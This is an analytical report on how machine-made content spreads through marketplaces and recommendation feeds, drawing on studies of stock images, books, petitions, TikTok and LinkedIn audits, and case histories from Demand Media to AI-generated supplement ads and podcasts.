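Viewing is free on Pixiv, so bookmarks there are weak evidence of whether AI images are worth buying. Sales on a large stock-image marketplace are better evidence. In December 2022, the marketplace began letting artists sell labelled AI images but kept a ban in some markets, which serve as the comparison group. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, estimates that image production rose by 136% and total sales by 82%. Goldberg also estimates that production of non-AI images fell by 15%, their sales by 28%, and the number of artists actively making them by 29%.

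Buyers evidently wanted many of the AI images. The platform reviews every submission by hand for technical quality and originality, which may have kept out the worst images, so results could differ in an unfiltered market. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size, because an earlier version of the paper, Goldberg and Lam (2025), *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, reported much smaller gains, with production up 78% and sales up 39%.

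The two versions also emphasise different things about variety. Goldberg and Lam found that the variety of images rose by 28% to 35%. Goldberg finds that AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics and that other artists respond by moving into niches, as producers did in the simulations by Yao and colleagues. These findings can both be true, because many similar images can still include some new ones. But niches may offer artists little protection, since AI images took over some of the smallest markets almost completely in the 2025 version.

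Goldberg reports that quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% for images made without AI, the latter probably because weaker artists left. The earlier version used predicted sales as a proxy for quality.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, while average use and ratings fell. The number of modestly successful books still rose, and another version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, estimates that AI books raised the benefit to readers by 7% in 2025. Authors who were already active maintained their output of books written without AI, unlike the illustrators on Pixiv.

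Producers who keep their output steady can still earn less. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 novels sold on Amazon, nearly all of them self-published. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12% of sales. The number of titles selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, but revenue grew only 8.9-fold.

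In that last comparison, titles would outgrow revenue even if nobody used AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts with few titles. More accumulate over time, and many of the older ones sell only a few copies. Chakrabarty and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, using each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. Among books that sold and had no AI text, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre where AI text appeared latest and least. Crowding would produce this pattern, but the researchers call the evidence associational, and genres differ in many other ways.

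Of 824 authors who released a book with substantial AI text, fewer than half (311) published more per month over the following year than before. Among the 385 who released another such book, 287 published more, but counting only authors who released another book makes an increase much more likely.

### One writing tool for every petition

People in these markets chose among many tools and prompts, but the petition site Change.org gave its users a single tool with one model and one hidden prompt. The tool launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses Australia as the control group and estimates that more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated.

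With access to the tool, the median petition became 49% longer, up from 110 words. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23%, from 0.240 to about 0.296 on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to it more persuasive and better written. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. There is no sign that the tool helped the causes, and the number of people starting petitions did not rise.

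Before the tool arrived, length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences predicted a petition's success. Once the tool supplied all of these, the connection weakened or even reversed. One likely reason is that a long, careful petition used to be a sign of a committed author, who would also share it with friends and neighbours. Corpus and colleagues suggest this explanation, as well as suspicious readers and a lack of local substance, but they cannot tell from their data which matters most. Under any of these explanations, a production algorithm that learned from past petitions would have copied features that stopped working once everyone had them.

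Results differ when AI writes only the label for an item, such as its title. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) describes a field experiment in which a video platform gave producers AI-written titles. Views of videos made for enjoyment rose by about 1.8%, while views of practical videos, which already tended to have more detailed titles, fell by 1.4%.

### Would software respond faster, or more alike?

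People made the production decisions in all of these studies, even when a generator produced the content. None of the studies measured how a fully automated producer reacts to a ranking change, so the claims below about speed and uniformity are inferences.

Software would probably react faster than the French outlets, which hesitated because video was expensive and the reward uncertain. A generator that can make either format cheaply removes much of that expense. The ad systems at Douyin and Baidu already refresh within hours or a day. But the outlets' slowness had an advantage. Instagram partly reversed course after twelve weeks, before most of them had changed anything. Fast producers would have filled the feed with video by then, and Instagram could have mistaken the extra engagement for approval of the new design.

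However, a quick response may not be the one the platform intends. Bauer and Soulié estimate that even after the change, a video post drew about 26% less engagement than a comparable picture post. A program set to maximise likes and comments per post would therefore, on average, have stayed with pictures, while one set to follow whichever format was growing would have switched to video in May.

How uniformly producers respond depends on how many of them share a model. While Change.org was testing its tool, experiments with the prompt showed up as spikes in petition style across whole countries. This is direct evidence that one setting can change thousands of texts at once, though Change.org changed the setting itself and no ranking signal was involved. Producers with separate models and data might differ as much as the French outlets did, or they might converge anyway if they all optimize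 for the same score.

Some people reacted in ways that a program would not unless someone built the reaction in. Illustrators on Pixiv moved away from crowded subjects, which helps preserve variety. Software could do the same if its instructions rewarded neglected topics. Artists on Lofter withdrew at least partly because they disliked what the platform was doing. An automated producer would keep posting, so a policy that offends artists could raise the machine-made share of a feed even if no generator increased its output.

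## How much machine-made content feeds show, and how audiences respond

Most uploads reach few viewers, so a platform can host a lot of machine-made content that rarely appears in people's feeds. To measure how far this content has spread, researchers need to count what people see, but platforms rarely give them the data. The two best-known counts from 2026 come from companies with a stake in the subject. Kapwing sells online video-editing software that includes AI tools, and Pangram sells a detector for AI-written text.

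### Counts on TikTok and LinkedIn

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which uses data from May 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos on its For You page (59%) as "AI slop". In the same test on a new YouTube account, it classed 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) as AI slop.

Kapwing's "slop" category mixes how a video was made with how good it is. Kapwing defines slop as "careless, low-quality content" that people make with automatic tools to farm views or sway opinion. In practice, its checkers counted videos with obviously AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. They would therefore have missed AI-generated videos that looked real, and could have counted carefully researched videos with obvious AI visuals.

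One account also can't show how much feeds differ between users. TikTok treats viewing time as a sign of interest, so if the checkers lingered on suspicious videos to decide whether they were machine-made, the feed may have shown more of them. Kapwing doesn't say how long the checkers spent on each video.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in their academic audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They ran the experiment 15 times with fresh accounts, and their baseline accounts skipped every video after 0.2 to 2 seconds. They studied cooking, fitness and sports betting content, but a count of machine-made videos could use the same method.

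The 59% is an estimate of what TikTok shows new users. TikTok starts them on popular videos for a broad audience, adjusted for location and language, and personalises the feed as it learns what they watch. Even a perfect count on new accounts would therefore not describe a typical user's feed.

For a separate, larger count in Kapwing's report, checkers reviewed 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular hashtags in 20 categories. They classed 57.4% of children's videos as slop, along with 35.0% in science and education and 33.8% in health, but less than 2% in fitness, music and fashion. Under the tag #cartoonkids, only three of 100 videos were human-made. How much slop a person sees must therefore depend heavily on the kinds of videos they watch.

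In April 2026, Pangram released a browser extension that checks posts for AI-generated text as users scroll, and some users agreed to share the results. By July, Pangram had data on 1,002,627 posts from five platforms. Its widely quoted figure of 41% for LinkedIn covers only posts of more than 250 words, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The table shows the share of posts that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, based on figures in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

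| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The share across all five platforms was 13.8%, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. Pangram left out anything under 50 words, which its detector cannot classify reliably, so the figures don't cover short comments and captions.

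Pangram puts its false positive rate at one human text in 10,000, but a study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, suggests a higher rate for a related detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a free model from Pangram, which flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Some of those pages may have come from older text-generating software, but most of the 1% is probably error. A 1% false positive rate would lower the LinkedIn figure only slightly, from 41% to about 40%.

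The choice of users matters more. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the data are probably a "lower bound", because people who install a detector are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people whose feeds are already full of such text also have the most reason to install one. Pangram also counted each post once, however many of its users saw it, so the 41% is a share of distinct posts. AI text's share of what people read could be higher or lower.

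A second detection company, Originality.ai, had found an even higher share in January. It rated 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts "likely AI", according to PPC Land, though the posts came from only 99 influential profiles.

The share of AI-written pages on the wider web gives a rough idea of how much machine-made content in feeds simply reflects what people now publish. Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English-language pages in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center notes that Dolezal and colleagues got the same 35% figure for newly published websites by a different method. Growth may have slowed for some kinds of writing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by Graphite, a digital marketing agency, in which the share of articles, blog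 posts and listicles that were mainly AI-generated stayed near 50% for more than a year.

### Supply or amplification

A feed can be full of machine-made content because people upload a lot of it, because the ranker favours it, or both. Let s be the machine-made share of the items a feed could show. Let k be the number of times it shows an average machine-made item for each time it shows an average human-made one. Then

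feed share = k × s ÷ (k × s + 1 − s)

Kapwing's 59% is consistent with very different combinations of supply and ranking. If 59% of the available videos were slop, k would be 1 and the ranker would be neutral. If 20% were slop, k would be nearly 6. If 80% were, k would be about 0.36, and TikTok would be suppressing slop while still showing a lot of it.

Kapwing suggests saturation as one explanation, since TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but that number is hard to use without the total number of videos. Kapwing's hashtag count can't give s either, because TikTok also chooses which videos to feature on those pages. No category in the count exceeded 57.4%, so no mix of the 20 categories would reach the new account's 59%, and most would fall far short. This suggests that the new account's feed contained more slop than TikTok's hashtag pages generally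 do, but the evidence comes from a single account.

A ranker can amplify machine-made content without any rule in its favour. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how users understand "AI slop", reports that Facebook vice president Jagjit Chawla said the company treats such content the same as human-made content. How far it spreads then depends on likes and shares. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that, among TikTok search results, users shared posts with AI imagery about 1.15 times as often as other posts. That would give such posts a modest advantage in any ranking that rewards shares. The posts with AI imagery were also newer, which the researchers attributed to the novelty of the technology rather than to TikTok favouring them.

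More uploads can also change a feed before viewers express any preference. Platforms commonly show each new upload to a small test audience to see how it performs. Suppose these trials take up 5% of viewing, and uploads triple. If every upload still gets the same number of test viewers, trials grow to 15% of viewing. If the platform keeps trials at 5%, each upload gets a third as many test viewers and the results become less reliable.

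*After One-Click Video* (2026) explores the second case in a toy model. When uploads tripled, good videos fell to about 7% of the top pool, the group of videos that the platform promotes most. The model assumes that producers design all the extra videos to just pass the trial, with a strong cover and first three seconds and little after that. The result depends mostly on this assumption, so the 7% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

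To separate supply from amplification, a platform would need to record each item's origin, when it became available and how often the feed showed it. Analysts could then compare machine-made and human-made items on the same topic, of the same age and from accounts of similar size. It would be better to run an experiment in which the platform shows a randomly chosen group of viewers a random draw from the available items and compares it with what the ranker shows everyone else. The machine-made share of the random draw would measure supply, and any difference in the ranked feed's share would be due to the ranker. TikTok, which already labels AI videos, could run this test on its own data.

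Outsiders can estimate the effect of ranking fairly closely on platforms that also offer an unranked feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's ranked For You feed with its chronological Following feed. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the ranked feed, and polarising posts 32.3% more common. Researchers could run an AI detector on the same two feeds to compare how much machine-made content each shows. For You also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, so part of any difference comes from the larger pool of posts rather than from ranking.

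AI-generated music makes up a much larger share of uploads to Deezer than of listening. Deezer, a French streaming service that also licenses its AI music detector to other companies, was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, or 39% of new music, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. By October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of new music on peak days, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In both sources, AI music accounts for 1–3% of streams.

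Much of that small share did not come from real listeners. Deezer judged up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI music would make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that several large services divide their revenue according to each artist's share of streams. An uploader can therefore try to profit by using bots to play the tracks, and listeners' lack of interest does nothing to discourage this. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects.

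These figures are weaker evidence about taste. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists, which pushes k towards zero regardless of what listeners would have liked. Streams also include decades of older music, while the upload figures cover only new tracks. Even so, uploads of AI music grew by about half in nine months, and its reported share of listening did not rise above 3%. A large supply therefore does not lead to much listening if the platform declines to promote it.

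### Meta's plan to generate content for its feeds

Meta itself intends to increase the supply of machine-made content. On the July 2026 call, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described two existing pools of content on Instagram and Facebook, one from friends and accounts that people follow and the other from creators they don't follow. The company's new image and video generators, Muse Image and Muse Video, would add what Meta called a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

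Meta is also changing how it chooses what to show. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said that language models now process every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram and record features such as its topic and tone. Meta's systems can then use those records to rank and recommend posts and enforce its rules. Software agents built on language models help its engineers by assessing content quality, detecting trends and testing changes to the ranking. More than half of the recommended content in Instagram's main feed is now less than a day old, over twice the share of a year earlier.

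Meta would have most of the parts of a closed loop: descriptions of every post, records of how people reacted, a program that spots trends, a generator and a ranker. The company did not say that trend-spotting agents will write briefs for Muse, or that they can change the live ranking without an engineer's approval. But connecting these parts would be fairly easy, and Meta already sells advertisers a tool that turns performance data into creative decisions.

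Personalised generation would also make it harder to separate the effects of supply and amplification. If Meta makes a video for one viewer and shows it to them, there is no independent pool of uploads to compare with the feed. A better measure would be the share of a person's viewing that the company gives to items it generated, and whether that share rises faster than viewers' interest in them.

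Most launches since July have been products other than feeds of generated posts. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in August. Meta had also released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its first frontier model. Neither is a feed of generated posts, so the number of Muse accounts doesn't show whether people want one.

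### Whether buyers and listeners push back

Audiences could slow the loop by ignoring machine-made content. Buyers on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games, films and 3D printing, appear to be doing so. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI-generated models make up one in six of those on the site but bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. On average, each one earns about an eighteenth as much as a human-made model. In CGTrader's survey, 20% of buyers had tried AI and found it not good enough, and only 4% of those who buy models for 3D printing said it works well.

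Part of the gap may come from age, price and position in search results. AI-generated models are probably newer on average, so they have had less time to sell, and they may be cheaper. CGTrader said that discovery and ranking become more important as AI uploads outgrow AI purchases. But these factors are unlikely to fully explain an eighteenfold difference. The table compares CGTrader with Deezer and the Amazon novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied.

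| Market | Machine-made share of supply | Machine-made share of use |
|---|---|---|
| 3D models on CGTrader | 17% of models | 1% of revenue |
| Novels on Amazon with over 25% AI text | 20% of titles | 12% of sales |
| Music on Deezer | Over 50% of new tracks on peak days | 1–3% of streams, many of them fraudulent |

Machine-made items underperform relative to their numbers in all three markets, but by very different margins. An AI-heavy novel sells a little over half as much as other novels, while buyers on the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg studied readily bought AI images. One likely reason is that some products have to do more than others. A 3D model with a faulty surface may not print at all, whereas a stock image only has to look right. A clip in a feed has to do even less, since it is free and only needs to hold attention for a few seconds. The CGTrader result for 3D models is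 therefore a poor guide to how audiences respond to machine-made content in feeds.

People say they are wary of machine-made music. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos, 67% said AI could reduce creativity in music production, and 54% expected it to bring more low-quality, generic songs. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) also reports that 80% want labels on AI music. Fewer want to avoid it altogether. Among streaming users, 41% would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% in 2025, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

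Many people already have AI-generated music in their libraries without knowing it. Among the streaming users surveyed, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. The two figures describe different groups, and the second counts anyone with even a single AI track. If everyone had 500 songs, 57% would have at least one AI track even if only about one song in 600 were AI-generated. That is close to AI music's low share of genuine listening on Deezer. Still, listeners can't reject AI music on principle if they don't know it is AI-generated, which limits how far their stated dislike can correct a feedback loop.

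Viewers who notice that a post is AI-made may still help it spread by criticizing it. Kapwing quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy as saying that comments attacking an AI post often get far more likes than the post itself. A ranker that counts comments in a post's favor could show the post to more people because of this backlash. The extra sharing of AI imagery on TikTok is just as ambiguous, since people share videos to mock them as well as to recommend them.

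Meta said that time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and credited most of the growth to better recommendations. The growth means that any irritation with machine-made posts didn't drive away enough people to outweigh the gains from better recommendations. It doesn't show that people enjoy these posts, because Meta gave no separate figures for them.

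### Who uses the controls

Platforms have begun to offer more direct ways to object. In July 2026 LinkedIn announced a button that marks a post as "seems like AI slop". *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than a million people used it in the first two weeks. That is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, though many of them rarely visit.

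LinkedIn also said that members' views of such posts had fallen 40% in a few weeks. The drop can't all be attributed to the button, because the company had already said that it would use its own detector to push AI-generated posts down the feed, and it was removing a feature that let people rewrite their posts with AI. LinkedIn also decides which posts count as slop, so a change in its classifier could alter the figure. Still, the drop shows how quickly a platform can reduce exposure once it decides to, even if most users do nothing.

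Other controls depend on users finding them. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets people exclude AI-generated tracks from their search results. Instagram and Facebook users can use "Your Algo" and "Shape Your Feed" to describe what they want to see. Meta said early results show over 80% retention among people who engage with the Facebook tool, but did not say how many people that was. People who seek out a control are also the most likely to keep using it.

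The best test of such controls comes from the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues. In each run, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos on its For You page, watching only those on the topic. The researchers then copied that viewing history onto several new accounts. Over the next 200 videos, some of these accounts marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested" and others simply skipped them. Both reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed, but marking videos usually worked better than skipping them. Users may not find the "Not Interested" option, though, because it appears only in the Share menu or after a long press on the video.

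In the last phase, some accounts stopped objecting and began watching the topic again. Many of their feeds soon filled with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. This suits someone who has changed their mind, but not someone who is trying to give up a habit and lapses. A platform can't tell the two apart from viewing data alone. If feeds treat machine-made videos like the topics in the audit, a person who asks for fewer of them and then watches a few may well get them back.

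### From what people watch to what they think

The evidence so far concerns what people see and click. A loop could also change their opinions and tastes, which would change what they click on next. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) reviewed the research on this cycle in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*. They divided the cycle into three links: what people engage with affects what a recommender shows them, what they are shown affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. Other researchers had demonstrated each link in at least some setting, but the effects tended to be small or to depend on the context.

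The first link is the most certain, since recommenders are designed to respond to engagement. Bots that watch partisan or unhealthy weight-loss videos tend to get more of them. Stray and colleagues warn that bots behave more rigidly than people and can therefore exaggerate how much extreme content a recommender shows. Kaplan and colleagues compared signals much more cleanly by using copied accounts, but those accounts were also bots.

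Evidence that exposure changes minds comes mostly from advertising and older media. Political advertisements that are not personalised seem to have little effect on how people vote, and watching more Fox News has a modest effect. Facebook raised voter turnout with a message at the top of the feed, and it changed the emotions people expressed in their posts by altering the emotional tone of what they saw.

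On average, people's opinions only weakly affect what they engage with. People prefer material that agrees with them, but their tendency to avoid material that disagrees is much weaker. In one study that the review cites, users of white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo News readers to visit the *New York Times* site within a month. They may have followed a link from a hostile post, or read only the articles that suited them.

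Nobody had shown a complete loop, and the separate results can't simply be combined, because each study measured something different. One might measure the political slant of videos, another voting, and a third how many days people read a newspaper. Stray and colleagues also caution against treating a small average effect as proof of safety. A recommender might affect a few people strongly and most people hardly at all, or its influence might build up over years of similar content, which short experiments would miss.

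The second link matters most for the mathematical models. The "winner lock-in" that Wei, Xie and colleagues describe requires exposure to make people like a style more, and the review gives only modest reason to expect a large effect of this kind. But output can narrow without that effect, as in the two-style example with fixed tastes.

Stray and colleagues propose testing the whole cycle with real users of one platform and the same measures throughout. To study violent extremism, for example, researchers would rate how extreme each video is, track what people watch and what the recommender offers them, and survey their sympathy for violence. They would then test each link in the cycle with a separate experiment. In one, they would use a browser extension to engage with extreme videos in the background and see how the recommendations change. A study of automated production would also need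 to measure what producers and generators make after the audience's behaviour changes.

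## Case reports of automated commissioning

Reporters, lawyers and companies have described several loops from the first brief to the final outcome. These accounts have no control groups, but they include details that experiments leave out, such as who could have stopped an item and how the operation ended.

| Case | What shaped the brief | Who or what made the item | What distributed it | Where a person could intervene |
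|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Media's how-to articles | Software, using search terms and ad prices | Freelancers | Google and the company's own sites | Choosing topics, wording titles, editing drafts |
| Children's videos on YouTube | Popular search words | Animators and actors, with an unknown amount of automation | YouTube's search and recommendations | Before upload, or after complaints |
| AI images on Facebook | Earlier posts with many likes | Image generators | Facebook's feed | Before posting |
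| Supplement videos on TikTok Shop | Scripts that had already sold products | Video and voice generators | TikTok's feed | Before posting |
| Inception Point AI's podcasts | Software that tracked trends and searches | Language models and synthetic voices | Search in podcast apps | Choosing topics, and listening to hard news |
| Articles aimed at AI search | Software that looked for gaps in chatbots' answers | Language models | ChatGPT and similar services | Before publication |

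### Demand Media before Google's change

Demand Media, a California company launched in 2006, automated commissioning while people still wrote every article. In WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, the *Wired* writer Daniel Roth explained the company's method with an example from around 2009. An algorithm looked for words that many people searched for, that advertisers paid well to appear beside, and that few existing pages covered. It found "cake" and "butterfly", and a second algorithm collected longer searches containing both words. One proofreader turned these searches into a headline for 8 cents, and another improved it for 8 cents more, producing "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor checked it for $2.50.

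The article therefore cost $17.66. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010), the company projected a return of $1.58 on each dollar spent on written content in the third quarter of 2008. At that rate, the butterfly article would bring in about $28. Roth said that the algorithm's titles were worth five times as much in revenue as those the company's editors had come up with, but he thought some of the results were worthless, some were pretty good and none were great.

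By 2010 Demand Media was adding more than 5,000 pieces a day, and freelancers could usually choose from about 270,000 open topics. Its sites attracted nearly 59 million visitors that September, compared with 33 million for the *New York Times* site. The company had lost $22 million in 2009 on revenue of $198.5 million, 45% of which came from a separate business registering domain names.

In its annual report for 2013 (*Form 10-K*), Demand Media said that software identified topics, but editors selected the suitable ones and other people edited and fact-checked the drafts. Nicholas Spangler, who wrote for the company for a week and reported on it in Columbia Journalism Review, found that editors could be stricter about whether a draft matched its title than about whether the title made sense. For an assignment called "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies", he suggested renting ponies,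 and an editor sent the draft back because the title specified no ponies. He then proposed yaks and camels, and the editor objected that Spangler had no authority for recommending them. Both objections were reasonable, but neither addressed the odd title, and a second failed draft ended the assignment.

### How Google broke the loop

Demand Media depended heavily on Google for distribution. In the second quarter of 2010, about 40% of page views on the company's own sites came from search engines, mostly Google, according to the share-offering documents quoted in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO*. Google also supplied many of the ads, and its advertising and content deals with Demand Media brought in 38% of the company's revenue in 2012.

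In *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (24 February 2011), Google announced a ranking change that noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries. The change, later known as Panda, lowered the rankings of sites that copied others or gave users little of value. Google did not name any companies. As a check, it compared the results with the sites that users of a new browser extension had blocked, and found that the change addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites.

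eHow, Demand Media's largest site, came through the first round unharmed. In Fortune's *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update* (2011), its score on a visibility index from the search consultancy Sistrix rose from 270 to 310. In April, Google (2011) extended the change to all English-language users, reached further into less-visited sites, and began using data on blocked sites in some cases. Sistrix then estimated that eHow had lost 66% of its search visibility. Adweek's *Demand Media* reports that the company called this "significantly overstated". It also said that it expected page views in the second quarter to grow at least as fast as they had a year earlier, as TheDomains' *Demand Media Issues Statement On Google's Panda & It's Effect on eHow* (2011) records.

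eHow was vulnerable because it had many articles on the same topics, such as how to spot a fake Rolex, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. Automated commissioning may well have caused this repetition. If software treats every search phrase as a separate gap, it can order five articles that answer one question, and each may look profitable by itself.

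Demand Media declined more slowly than is usually described. Its total revenue rose 28% in 2011 to $324.9 million, and its revenue from content and media rose 37%, according to *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views* (2012). But in November 2011, Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011) reported a 20% drop in search referrals and a 12% drop in eHow's page views. Search Engine Land's *Google Panda Update Costs Demand Media $6.4 Million In 4th Quarter?* notes that the company had also cut the number of assignments it gave writers, several months after Google's ranking change.

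eHow's US audience fell from 70.5 million visitors in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the figures in the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. By February 2014 it was about 30 million. In the first quarter of that year, revenue from the company's own sites was down 32% on a year earlier, leaving out a business it had bought, as TheDomains' *Demand Reports Registrar Revenue Up 11% But eHow Content Continues To Decline* (2014) shows.

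Other things changed over those three years, so the 2011 update can't account for the whole fall. But the company did blame its falling site revenue in late 2013 on fewer referrals from search engines, in results carried by TheDomains' *Demand Reports Registrar Revenue Increases 12% In 4Q* (2014). It could also do little to fix the problem. Its algorithms could still find titles that looked profitable, because people were searching for the same things, but Google had changed which pages it ranked highly.

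### Children's videos and Facebook images

In November 2017, the artist and writer James Bridle published *Something Is Wrong on the Internet*, an essay about children's videos on YouTube. Many had titles strung together from popular search words, and they combined the same nursery rhymes, toys and cartoon characters in many variations. Some were merely odd, with characters' heads on the wrong bodies, while others showed familiar characters being hurt. Producers seemed to be making videos to suit YouTube's search and recommendation systems, which promoted videos that resembled ones children already watched.

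Bridle could not tell how much of this was automated. Some videos looked as if software had assembled them from stock animations, but others had human actors performing similar combinations of keywords. Although the case is good evidence that keywords shaped the briefs, it is only weak evidence of a closed loop. The repetition also does not explain all the violence, since some people may have made cruel parodies for fun.

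Two days before the essay appeared, Sapna Maheshwari's *New York Times* article *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters* reported that such videos had also reached YouTube's app for children. YouTube relied largely on automatic filters and on parents to report what got through. Here too the distributor stepped in, removing thousands of videos and taking advertising off many more, but only after the publicity and after journalists and parents had done much of the detecting.

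Generative models later made this kind of copying much cheaper. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One of these images was among Facebook's 20 most-viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Facebook also showed unlabelled AI images to people who did not follow the pages.

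Money explains much of the supply of AI-generated images on Facebook. In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (2024), 404 Media traced many of them to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who earned bonuses from Facebook based on how their posts performed. They learned how to do this from online courses and copied subjects that had already done well. One set of instructions included asking a chatbot for ten prompts for pictures of Jesus that would bring high engagement. The chatbot had no access to Facebook's data, so it produced the prompts from its training. Feedback came through the page owner, who saw the likes and payments and decided what to ask for next.

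Facebook both distributed the content and paid for it, so it could have broken the loop by changing either its ranking or its bonuses. It has since tightened its payment rules, but no single event like Google's update ended the pages.

### Supplement videos on TikTok Shop

Creators on TikTok Shop can earn a commission when viewers buy a product through their videos, which ties production to sales instead of views. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* shows how bad this incentive can be for buyers.

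In a YouTube tutorial, one creator explained how he advertised Rosabella, a supplement brand. He copied the script from another account's video about liver health and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the ingredient. He then generated footage of one woman speaking on a stage and another pointing at her and urging viewers to listen. The video drew 1.3 million views, and he said he earned $67,420 from it. He recommended making the presenter look as old as the intended buyers because he said they would find her more credible.

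Rosabella also relied on repetition. A job advertisement asked for ten AI videos a day, "following our preset scripts and styles". The brand's founder said it had paid creators more than $400,000 in one month. Both he and the creator were recruiting others to the business, so they had reason to exaggerate the income.

A person who could have stopped each video handled it before it went out. But that person earned a commission on sales, and so made more money when a false claim sold more bottles. Adding a human step therefore did little to keep out false claims that sold well.

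Humann, which sells competing beetroot supplements, sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, in February 2026. It alleges that Ambrosia used a private chat group to direct hundreds of TikTok videos and ads, many of which featured fictitious AI-generated doctors. Ambrosia replied that Humann had presented no facts plausibly showing that Ambrosia induced the creators' conduct. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products. The US Food and Drug Administration had separately recalled a Rosabella product over drug-resistant salmonella.

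Other sellers have automated more of the process. Some brands use AI to make several versions of a post that did well, and TikTok's automated ad system, GMV Max, pushes more of this material into the feed, according to a Business Insider story summarised in Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop side hustlers are losing affiliate income to AI-generated influencer videos* (2026). If the seller based each new batch on sales from the previous one, the loop would be mostly closed.

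Sellers can also discourage AI-generated content. EMARKETER's *AI reshapes TikTok Shop's affiliate playbook* reports that SharkNinja, a household appliance maker, told its affiliates they would lose their commissions if they used such content to promote its products. TikTok Shop has since restricted AI voices in promotional videos, according to PPC Land's *TikTok Shop's quality rules ban AI voices and still images from LIVEs* (2026).

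### Inception Point AI's podcasts

Inception Point AI automated more of the process than any of the earlier operations. In 2025 it had eight employees and released about 3,000 podcast episodes a week. In TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* (2025), the company's chief executive, Jeanine Wright, described software that scanned the internet and gave staff a list of ideas. An employee chose a topic and matched it with one of about 120 artificial hosts, and the system then generated the episode in about an hour.

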